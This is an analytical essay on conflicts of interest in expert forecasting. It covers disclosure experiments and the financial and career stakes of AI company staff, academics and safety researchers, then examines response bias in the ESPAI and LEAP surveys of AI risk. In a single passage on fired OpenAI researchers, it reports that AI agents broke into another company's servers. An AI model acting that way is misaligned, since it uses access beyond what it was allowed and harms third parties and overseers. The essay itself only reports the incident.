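Comparing groups also cannot reveal a bias that they all share. *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy* (Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues, 2012) reports that the 60 experts in the Harvard and Italian elicitations almost unanimously recommended large increases in government spending on nuclear research. They may have been right, but most of them worked in a field that would benefit. Similarly, the lack of an affiliation effect in solar power could mean that stakes did not matter, or that academics and industry experts were equally hopeful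 about solar panels.

### Experiments on admitting a conflict

Experimenters can avoid much of this problem by assigning stakes at random. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) did this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, mainly to test whether disclosing a conflict of interest protects the person receiving advice. Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, were either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator. The experimenters always paid estimators for accuracy. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy too, and paid others more if the estimator guessed too high. In half of the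 groups with this conflict, estimators saw a note about it in large bold type directly under the advice.

Advisers also gave a private estimate of each jar's value and earned a bonus if it was accurate. This let the experimenters compare what advisers believed with what they said, which wasn't possible in the energy or drug studies. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
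|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The conflict raised the average advice by 22%, and disclosing it doubled the increase. Most of this increase went beyond what the advisers privately believed. Advisers who disclosed a conflict gave advice $7.68 higher than advisers with no conflict, but their private estimates were only $1.33 higher. The difference in private estimates could be chance, though it might also mean that some advisers had started to believe their own exaggerations.

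Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the audience to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect known as moral licensing.

The estimators discounted the advice more after a disclosure, but not enough. Their guesses were 28% higher than those of estimators whose advisers had no conflict. Estimators who saw a disclosure had no good way to work out the right discount, since they knew which way the adviser would lean but not how far.

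The evidence on estimators is weaker than the evidence on advisers. Neither the extra discounting after disclosure nor the rise in estimators' guesses was statistically significant. Students also tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice sometimes brought a guess closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, at $18.14, but individual guesses were further off than without it, partly because they were more scattered.

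In another experiment, by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high answer. Their answers moved towards the suggestion anyway, and none of the warnings made a significant difference. This suggests that readers may not adjust a published estimate after seeing a list of the expert's shareholdings.

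### What later experiments found

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports further experiments, including one on house prices. Sunita Sah later repeated the main part of that work and again found that advisers gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict. She found little or no evidence that disclosure changed the estimates of the people they advised or how much those people discounted the advice.

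In experiments reported in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosing a conflict of interest could reduce bias where advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increase it where they thought the norm was self-interest. *Nothing to Declare* reports three experiments in which disclosure could also help if advisers were able to turn down the conflict, perhaps because they preferred having nothing to disclose.

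Studies disagree about whether disclosure reduces bias when advisers have reputations to protect. Koch and Schmidt found that it did when advisers could build a reputation and the audience got feedback. Church and Kuang found that it also did when the audience could punish bad advice. But in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which also used coin jars, Deck and Tracy concluded that mandatory disclosure could make bias worse even when advisers had reputations to protect. They also concluded that it might be unnecessary when advisers competed for clients.

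Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reviewed the disagreement and argued that the favourable experiments had made lying unrealistically easy to detect. In Koch and Schmidt's experiment, advisers knew that the true value lay within a narrow range, so an answer outside it was plainly a lie. In Church and Kuang's, an adviser who had given bad advice was certain to lose money if the audience chose to impose a penalty. By contrast, a doctor who recommends her sponsor's drug can nearly always say she thought it was best for the patient, and often she will believe it.

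This is a strong objection, and it applies even more to forecasts of events decades away. But Cain had his own earlier findings to defend. The review lists no conflicts of interest, which shows how little readers can learn from a standard declaration about an author's commitment to a position.

Moral licensing is also a somewhat doubtful explanation, because many recent attempts to replicate it have failed. *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect* (2025), a preregistered meta-analysis, links the strength of the licensing effect to whether someone is watching. If that is right, disclosure could have different effects in a public panel and an anonymous questionnaire.

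Panel members may also not want to discount a colleague's view in front of her. Cain and Banker describe experiments in which people felt more pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, since rejecting it might look like an accusation. The pressure eased when they could ignore the advice without the adviser knowing. Telling a whole panel about one member's ties, as the 1996 nuclear waste position recommends, would therefore probably work better if the others could revise their own estimates in private.

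Respondents to a large anonymous survey usually have less reason to exaggerate after disclosing a tie than the coin-jar advisers did. Each adviser was trying to persuade one estimator and knew that the estimator had seen the warning. A respondent who reports her shares confidentially to the survey team will not expect readers to discount her answer, because they never see it on its own.

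## What stakes do AI experts and survey sponsors have, and which way do they push?

To correct for a stake, a survey team has to know which way the stake pushes the answer. In AI this is often unclear, because the same person can benefit in different ways from high and low estimates of the danger.

### Company employees

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that its employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and over 1.1 billion other share awards, together worth more than $270 billion at the first day's closing price. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September.

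Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the average Anthropic employee's holding at over $40 million, but a few very large holdings raise that average. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. The typical employee therefore probably holds about $10 million, and would lose about $1 million if the share price fell by 10%. At OpenAI, stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Fortune (2026).

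This money could push estimates of risk down or up. Alarm could bring regulation and hurt the share price, which is a reason to give low estimates. But a high estimate can also advertise the product, because a system that could threaten humanity must be powerful, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large companies.

Readers of Anthropic's share prospectus disagreed about how strongly it warned of existential risk. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, wrote that Anthropic wanted every investor to know that its product poses existential risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the document mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot". A prospectus is also a poor guide to what a company believes, because American companies have to warn investors about serious risks and investors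 can sue a company that leaves one out.

An AI company employee can do almost nothing to raise the value of her shares by slanting one anonymous survey answer among thousands. Her stake is more likely to affect what she believes. Someone who builds AI systems for a living and owns $10 million in company shares has a strong reason not to conclude that the work is reckless.

Giving the money away only partly removes the stake. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, and Fore reports that they have pledged 80% of their equity. At the first closing price, each would keep nearly $5 billion of about $23 billion. They would also still want a high share price, because it would give their charities more to spend.

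### Is a call to slow down against a company's interest?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower improvement in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked for outside evaluators inside every leading company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with China. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would set speed limits on AI that builds better AI.

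A chief executive who asks for limits on his own business seems to be speaking against his interest, which normally makes a statement more believable. VandeHei and Allen (2026) made roughly this argument in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, noting that most businesses have fought limits on competition and concluding that "maybe we should believe them".

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs, which a large company with one family of models can absorb but makers of many small custom models cannot. He had already objected to the September plan. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to,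 and to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel".

Sacks's suspicion extends beyond opponents of regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. He points out that Amodei wanted the government to require practices Anthropic had already adopted, and was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Karpf has criticised technology executives' manifestos for years, so his concession that Amodei is sincere probably deserves some extra weight.

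How much a warning should change a reader's mind depends on how likely an unworried executive would be to give the same warning:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the warning if he is worried ÷ chance of the warning if he is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that an executive privately considers the danger high. If a worried executive would call for a slowdown 80% of the time and an unworried one only 10% of the time, hearing the call should raise the reader's estimate to 67%. If regulation is so profitable that an unworried executive would make the same call 60% of the time, the estimate should rise only to 25%. Sacks and his opponents are in effect arguing about whether the figure for unworried executives is closer to 10% or 60%.

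Some details of Amodei's plan favour a low number. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas, and that complying with the law should not protect AI companies from liability. A company seeking regulatory capture would normally want the opposite on both. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, including Anthropic's. Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks.

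Other details favour a higher number. In September, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If that is true, Anthropic gives up little by asking for it, and the request reveals little about what he believes. By contrast, Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, described the leading companies' new position as safety over growth "even at a cost". In November, Amodei claimed that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. This would be better evidence if outsiders could measure how much it gave up.

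Sacks's point about fixed costs is sound, but it does not explain why Amodei would refuse protection from lawsuits. The simplest explanation is that Amodei believes the danger is serious and also prefers remedies that Anthropic can accept. Even if we were certain he was sincere, he could still be wrong about the risk.

Amodei's position may also push him towards the middle. Mowshowitz observes that Amodei has to believe careful companies can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, because otherwise he couldn't justify building the technology. An executive in his place needs the danger to be large enough to require a careful company but small enough for that company to continue. A survey team that looked only for suspiciously low or high answers would miss this kind of bias.

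### What employees are free to say

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

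Former employees are useful survey respondents because they know how a company works and no longer need its approval to keep their jobs. Under the old terms, a former employee who said in a survey that she saw a 30% chance of catastrophe would probably not have broken her promise. But she might have withheld that answer to avoid risking much of her savings.

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company called it a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no further details.

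The researchers disagreed. Korbak said the company had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident in which its AI agents broke into another company's servers. He said talking to METR was his job. The researchers' letter said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The researchers also feared that the company's statements about their dismissals would discourage others from disagreeing openly.

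Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published what the three shared. For a survey, their former colleagues' beliefs about the case may matter more than who is right. An employee who thinks Korbak lost his job for talking to an evaluator will be careful with any outside researcher, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

This fear probably affects the reasons employees give more than the probabilities they report. Altman and Amodei both warn publicly about losing control of AI, so an employee who reports a high probability is hardly defying her employer. Explaining that probability could be riskier if her reasons depend on what she has seen an unreleased model do. She only has to give the number on an anonymous questionnaire, but a panel like those in nuclear safety also needs her explanation, which her employer may forbid her to give.

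VandeHei and Allen cite a colleague's report that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic think the companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. People who talk to reporters are not a random sample, but the report shows that some employees worry despite owning valuable shares.

### Academics with company support

Companies support academics with research grants, computing time, part-time posts and internships for their students. The total value of this support is much harder to establish than that of employees' equity, because nobody has to list it in a stock-market filing. The prospect of a job may be worth more than any grant. Karpf mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000, and eight- or nine-figure offers from its competitors to top engineers.

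A professor who wanted to please an AI company would have to guess which answer it preferred. For years, a low estimate of the danger might have seemed the safe choice. By late 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies were asking for limits on AI, so a professor with a grant from one of them could please it with a high estimate. Her university position may also push her toward longer timelines, because professors have a larger role if human-level AI still requires new ideas. If today's methods will soon be enough, a company with enormous computers will probably build it.

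Adding a second corporate funder does not remove a bias towards the AI industry as a whole, because all the funders would benefit if people thought AI was important and the industry was responsible. Academics with several corporate funders may, however, have little reason to favour one of them, like doctors who take money from rival drug companies.

### Safety researchers

Many researchers who study catastrophic AI risk depend on donors who worry about that risk. Critics argue that these researchers need the risk to be high, because their jobs and standing would suffer if everyone concluded that AI was safe.

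Defenders reply that people who want to be rich and famous have much better options than safety research. They also object that the explanation fits any answer equally well, so it gives no reason to think that the answer is wrong. If safety researchers exaggerate the risk to protect their jobs, AI developers could equally play it down to protect their profits. The same argument could be used to dismiss climate scientists who warn about warming and experts who warn about nuclear war.

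The critics can answer that incentives differ in strength and deserve investigation case by case, just as courts hear evidence even though a good lawyer could argue plausibly for either side. That is fair, but the critics then need evidence beyond the incentive itself. For example, if donors' money raises risk estimates, researchers who leave for unrelated jobs should lower theirs, and safety researchers with company shares should give lower estimates than those who live on grants. Someone could also ask researchers in confidence which conclusions they would feel uncomfortable stating. Without such evidence, the argument is a good reason to check safety researchers' estimates, but not to ignore them.

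Self-selection could produce the same pattern without any pressure from donors. People who consider the danger negligible rarely spend their careers on it. Professional forecasters who come to see a high risk may also leave to work on safety, which lowers the average risk estimate among those who remain. Both kinds of movement could contribute to a gap between safety researchers and general forecasters.

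The most convenient belief for a safety researcher is that the danger is large and that more research would reduce it. Donors would have almost as little reason to fund research if extinction were nearly certain as if AI were harmless, so they do not simply reward the highest estimates of risk.

Researchers who evaluate companies' models may also hope to work for those companies. Karpf predicts that an evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's staff and does similar work for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply to join them, but he gives no figures on how many evaluators have done so. If he is right, an evaluator could have a donor who expects her to find danger and a future employer who might prefer that she find less.

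Donors and companies may also become harder to tell apart. At the first closing price, 80% of the Anthropic co-founders' shares was worth about $130 billion. If even 1% of this went to AI safety, the field would receive $1.3 billion, and researchers who had never worked for an AI company would rely on funding that depended on the value of one.

### Public sceptics and alarmists

People who have argued in public for years that AI is harmless, or that it will kill everyone, may earn money from books and lectures, but their main stake is their reputation. This probably pushes them to repeat what they have already said, though not always, because a well-known sceptic who becomes alarmed gets a lot of attention, as does an alarmist who changes her mind.

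Concern for their reputations may affect experts' definitions and dates more than their probabilities. A sceptic can protect an old prediction by deciding that whatever machines can now do was never real intelligence, and an alarmist can avoid being proved wrong by never giving a year. Survey questions with fixed definitions and deadlines make both harder.

### Policy staff

Policy staff share much of their employer's stake. Those at Anthropic or OpenAI may own shares, and those at campaign groups depend on donors, much as safety researchers do. Government officials usually have less money at stake, but they have policies to defend. On 29 September 2026, the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. An official who worked on it has a reason to think that the danger is small enough for voluntary measures. An official at an agency that tests AI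 models has a reason to think that the danger is too large for them, since the agency's budget depends on there being dangers to find.

Politics can also change which answer is convenient. In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reports that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and had come to see them as a political liability. An adviser who once gained influence by repeating their forecasts may now prefer to keep a distance from those leaders.

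### Early and late dates

People's incentives when forecasting the arrival of powerful AI may differ from their incentives when forecasting its risks. Every group has some reason to prefer an early arrival date and some reason to prefer a late one.

| Group | Reason to give an early date | Reason to give a late date |
|---|---|---|
| Company employees | Attracts investors and recruits | Reassures regulators |
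| Academics with company support | Makes their field look important | Leaves time for basic research |
| Safety researchers | Makes their grants urgent | Leaves time for their research to be useful |
| Public sceptics | Wins attention as a convert | Protects what they said before |
| Public alarmists | Keeps the warning urgent | Avoids a deadline that may pass quietly |
| Policy staff | Justifies new laws and budgets | Excuses waiting |

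For AI company employees, the financial pressure towards early dates is probably much stronger than the pressure towards late ones. Fried reports that Anthropic has committed to $637 billion of spending on computing. The spending makes sense if AI soon becomes far more capable and customers pay for it, but it could ruin the company if progress stalls. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that rivals will win if Anthropic fails.

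### Optimists are more likely to enter the field

Researchers could predict AI too early even if none of them had money at stake. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that the most optimistic of them choose to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. "Optimistic" here means expecting AI soon, whether or not it turns out well.

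Suppose that, with the same evidence, half of all informed people would expect human-level AI in 2040 and the other half in 2080, for an average of 2060. If the first half are four times as likely to become AI researchers, a survey of the field will give an average of 2048, twelve years earlier, even if everyone answers honestly.

AI Impacts compared predictions in a dataset from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI, who expected it several decades earlier than people outside the field. The samples were small. The dataset had 41 statements since 2000, and 29 of them came from AI or AGI researchers.

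Selection would produce these gaps, but AI Impacts acknowledges that expertise or wishful thinking could too. It treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the bias. Expertise has since become a more plausible explanation, because AI has advanced so quickly that many of the early dates now look better than the late ones. A survey team that had moved the forecasts twenty years later to correct for supposed optimism would probably have made them worse.

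If people who expect AI early are more likely to work on it, and people who expect disaster avoid building it, a survey of AI researchers would lean towards predicting that AI will arrive early and be safe. Safety researchers may also be selected for expecting AI early, but for expecting it to be dangerous as well. Surveying more of them could therefore balance the estimates of risk while making the bias in the dates worse.

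### Who pays for the surveys

Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, considers catastrophic AI risk one of its priorities. It has been a major funder of both AI Impacts, which runs ESPAI, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Critics worry that survey organisers with such a funder will want results that support its views, and may subtly adjust the survey to get them.

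The funder's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, so people looking for a financial motive could find one on each side.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods replies that the organisers have little reason to please anyone, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents, at about $50 each for some 2,000 people, to get answers from researchers who would otherwise not bother. The FAQ argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing a bias only to reintroduce it for a funder's sake.

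The payments are good evidence against a deliberate attempt to fill the survey with worried people. The point about easy funding is weaker, since donors who worry about catastrophe may fund such surveys readily because the results have supported their concern. The median estimate has been at least 5% in every round, and nobody knows whether the money would be as easy to find if it had been 0.01%.

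The reply also deals mainly with organisers who shade results to please a funder, but organisers may already agree with the funder. An organiser who thinks the danger deserves more attention will find questions about extinction interesting without any encouragement. AI Impacts writes that one reason to publish researchers' guesses is to disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a legitimate purpose, but an organiser who has it will prefer some results to others.

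AI Impacts volunteers a weakness that its critics could use. The main extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some respondents seem to have had outcomes other than extinction in mind, so shortening the result to a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. The organisers can word their own reports carefully but cannot stop journalists and campaigners from using the shorter version. A donor who wanted more public concern about AI could benefit from that even if the organisers had done nothing to please the donor.

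## Who answers AI surveys, and do groups with different stakes answer differently?

ESPAI and LEAP both report enough about their respondents for readers to check whether researchers who fear disaster are more likely to respond than their colleagues. Both also compare groups of experts with different stakes.

### Who replied to ESPAI

For the 2023 round, the ESPAI team collected about 21,800 names from the 2022 publications of six AI venues and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. About 1,600 addresses did not work. Of the other 18,459 people, 2,778 answered at least one question.

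Before the main survey, the team offered $50 to 1,003 randomly chosen authors and nothing to another 1,003. Substantially more of the first group replied, so the team offered $50 to everyone in the main survey. The questionnaire took a median of 16 minutes, and the team sent at least four reminders.

The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. But it linked to earlier surveys and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could have found out more.

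Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Company researchers, who probably have the most money at stake, were therefore the most underrepresented group. A $50 payment gives an engineer with valuable shares much less reason to reply than it gives a doctoral student.

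As in the first ESPAI round, the comparison could not cover people's opinions about AI.

### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. One reader of Grace's summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), said this could happen because many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and they would have answered differently.

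One of AI Impacts' replies is that hardly anyone left when the questions about extinction appeared. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

AI Impacts has links to the AI safety community, so its name might attract respondents who recognise it and share its concerns. In 2022, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or with no logo. Every combination got an initial response rate of 8% to 9%. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment, because she also changed other parts of the invitation and sent it in small batches.

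The logo comparison is also weak because it covers only the number of replies, not who sent them. A safety group's logo could attract ten worried researchers and put off ten unworried ones, which would make the answers more pessimistic without changing the response rate. A better test would be to compare the answers received under each logo.

The best check on whether fear of AI drew people to the survey is a question about how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, are unlikely to have responded because they feared AI, and few of them would have recognised the organisers. Their median probability for extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought about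 the subject "a great deal", so committed safety researchers cannot have been a large part of the sample.

This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the opposite selection, in which confident sceptics stay away. A sceptic who has thought hard about superintelligence and dismissed it would not appear in the "very little" group even if he replied. Hubert Dreyfus, who refused to answer Müller and Bostrom, was such a sceptic. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and only 12 out of tens of thousands did. One wanted to prevent the advocacy for slowing AI down that they expected such research to lead to, and another wanted to prevent it from drawing attention to long-term risks instead of present ones.

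How much selection would it take to change the result? On a question about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Suppose that people with this view were *k* times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of all the researchers invited would then be:

share = 0.58 ÷ (0.58 + 0.42 × *k*)

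The share is 58% if *k* is 1, 50% if *k* is about 1.4, and about 41% if *k* is 2. The true median is below 5% if *k* is greater than about 1.4.

A 1.4-fold difference in response rates is not enormous. Industry and academic researchers differed by more than that, although probably because of time and money rather than opinion. Opinion should have had a smaller effect because the invitation was so vague. The exact median is therefore less secure than AI Impacts suggests, but the broader finding is robust. Even if worried researchers had been twice as likely to reply, around four in ten of all invited researchers would see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

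### A larger survey and a missing round

A bigger sample would not solve this problem. A 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues included more than 4,000 people, 53% more than ESPAI. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of those invited replied, and the team excluded about 20% of the completed surveys. AI Impacts also criticises the team for choosing the survey population in a way that outsiders could not follow, and for not reporting any effort to measure or reduce non-response bias.

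Grace wrote this comparison to defend her own survey, ESPAI, so she had a reason to choose measures on which it does well. The difference in response rates still matters. A small difference in willingness to reply does no more harm when 96% of the people invited are missing than when 85% are, but the higher figure leaves room for a larger difference.

AI Impacts also ran ESPAI in 2024, but its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon" in June 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest published. Researchers gave those answers before the leading AI companies called for a slowdown and before Anthropic's share sale made many of its employees rich.

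### Company researchers and academics in ESPAI

Grace and colleagues broke down the answers to two questions about risk. In one, respondents divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The other was the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Extremely bad | Extinction or disempowerment |
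|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 12.75% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Academia | 10% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Studied in Asia | 15% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Studied in North America | 10% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| Had thought about it more | 15% | 25% | 5% | 9% |
| Had thought about it less | 10% | 30% | 5% | 5% |

Company researchers were slightly more hopeful about good outcomes than academics, as one might expect from people whose income depends on AI doing well. But both groups gave the same median probability for the worst outcomes. Answers differed more by where respondents took their first degree. Those who studied in Asia gave twice the median probability of extinction and expected high-level machine intelligence about 11 years earlier than everyone else.

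Equal medians can hide large differences between groups. Imagine 100 academics, of whom 60 answer 5% and 40 answer 50%, and 100 company researchers, of whom 60 answer 5% and 40 answer zero. Both groups have a median of 5%, but their means are 23% and 3%. A stake could therefore change the answers of a large minority of company researchers without changing the median.

"Industry" is also a poor measure of who has a stake. It includes both engineers with shares in leading AI companies and people who build fraud detectors for banks. "Academia" includes professors with company grants and students who hope for company jobs. This mixing tends to make any real difference between people with and without a stake look smaller.

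Answers vary more clearly with length of career. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 58% of all respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 54% of those with at least five years in their current field, 51% of those with at least ten, and 48% of those with at least twenty. People who have spent twenty years on a technology have more to lose from concluding that it is dangerous, but they have also seen earlier periods of excitement come to nothing, and some work on older methods. The number of citations made little difference, which is some evidence against reputation driving the pattern.

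All these gaps look small compared with the effects of wording. ESPAI asked half its respondents in what year high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and asked the other half how probable it would be by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34. ESPAI assigned the wordings at random, so neither stakes nor knowledge can explain the difference.

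Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to question format. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on the format. The low answers came from people asked to answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. AI Impacts doubts that this affects its own result much, because a researcher who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right for the median, but a comparison between two groups means little unless both answered the same question in the same format.

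### Who joined LEAP

LEAP, which began in June 2025, surveys a smaller number of experts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds. The 339 experts who completed at least one round were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

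LEAP is meant to include the people a policymaker would be likely to consult. Its organisers listed highly cited researchers, well-known economists, contributors to leading AI models, and staff of influential policy institutes. They also let people on the list recommend others, which added 172 names. Anyone added this way had to meet a minimum standard, such as 1,000 academic citations.

The four groups did not join at the same rate:

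| Group, as first listed | People on the full list | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

The final panel's numbers differ slightly because the organisers later sorted people by their current jobs. As in ESPAI, company staff were the hardest to recruit. LEAP pays experts about $167 for a survey that takes most of them about 45 minutes. That is more generous than ESPAI, but still very little to someone at a leading AI company. Some employees may also worry about what they are allowed to disclose, since LEAP asks for written reasons as well as numbers.

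Murphy and colleagues also checked for two ties closer to the stakes at issue, a connection to effective altruism and a job at a top AI lab. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and its donors fund much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. People connected to it made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents. Lab staff made up 18% of those invited and 8% of the respondents.

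These figures imply that people tied to effective altruism were more than twice as likely to take part as everyone else, while lab staff were about 40% as likely. LEAP cannot hide its topic as ESPAI does, because people need to know what a monthly panel is about before they join. The difference shows how strongly people's interests can affect who takes part when they know the topic. It is also well above the factor of 1.4 that could push ESPAI's median below 5%, which suggests that ESPAI's vague invitation is worth the effort.

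The size of each group depends on its definition. Murphy and colleagues counted people as tied to effective altruism if any of the following applied:

- They or their employer had ever had funding ties to the movement.
- They publicly endorsed it, or described themselves as belonging or close to it.
- Their work focused on effective altruism, AI safety, or global catastrophic or existential risks.

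The organisers made the definition broad because they wanted an upper limit. It combines having a financial stake, holding a strong view and working on a particular research subject. An AI safety professor who dislikes effective altruism and has never taken its money would count, and so would an economist who merely admires it. The 28% is therefore a reasonable warning about who was keen to join, but it does not measure the share of experts whose income depends on donors who worry about AI.

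The definition of a top lab is narrower, covering the ten organisations that developed the 20 AI models that took the most computing power to train, according to the research group Epoch AI. The paper calls them the "top 20 AI labs" at one point, although there are only ten. The definition excludes former employees who still hold shares and academics with lab funding. Some people may meet both definitions, since AI companies also employ safety researchers.

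When the organisers adjusted the sample to match the people they had invited, their main results hardly changed.

### Do LEAP's groups disagree?

Most questions in the first three rounds were about AI progress and its effects, such as how much work AI will assist or how much electricity it will use. None of these rounds included a question about the probability of extinction, so their results cannot confirm or contradict ESPAI's 5% estimate.

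The four groups of experts gave similar answers to these questions. Murphy and colleagues compared every pair of groups on each forecast where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant at the usual threshold, which they consider close to what chance would produce. Chance alone would give about 20, so the excess could be real. But the comparisons are not independent, because the same people answered all the questions, and a few unusual economists could produce several significant results at once.

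The result counts against the popular beliefs that economists are sceptical about AI and that people in the industry expect the fastest progress. The experts disagreed mostly with colleagues in their own field. A quarter of them thought AI would assist at most 9% of American work hours in 2030, and another quarter thought at least 30%.

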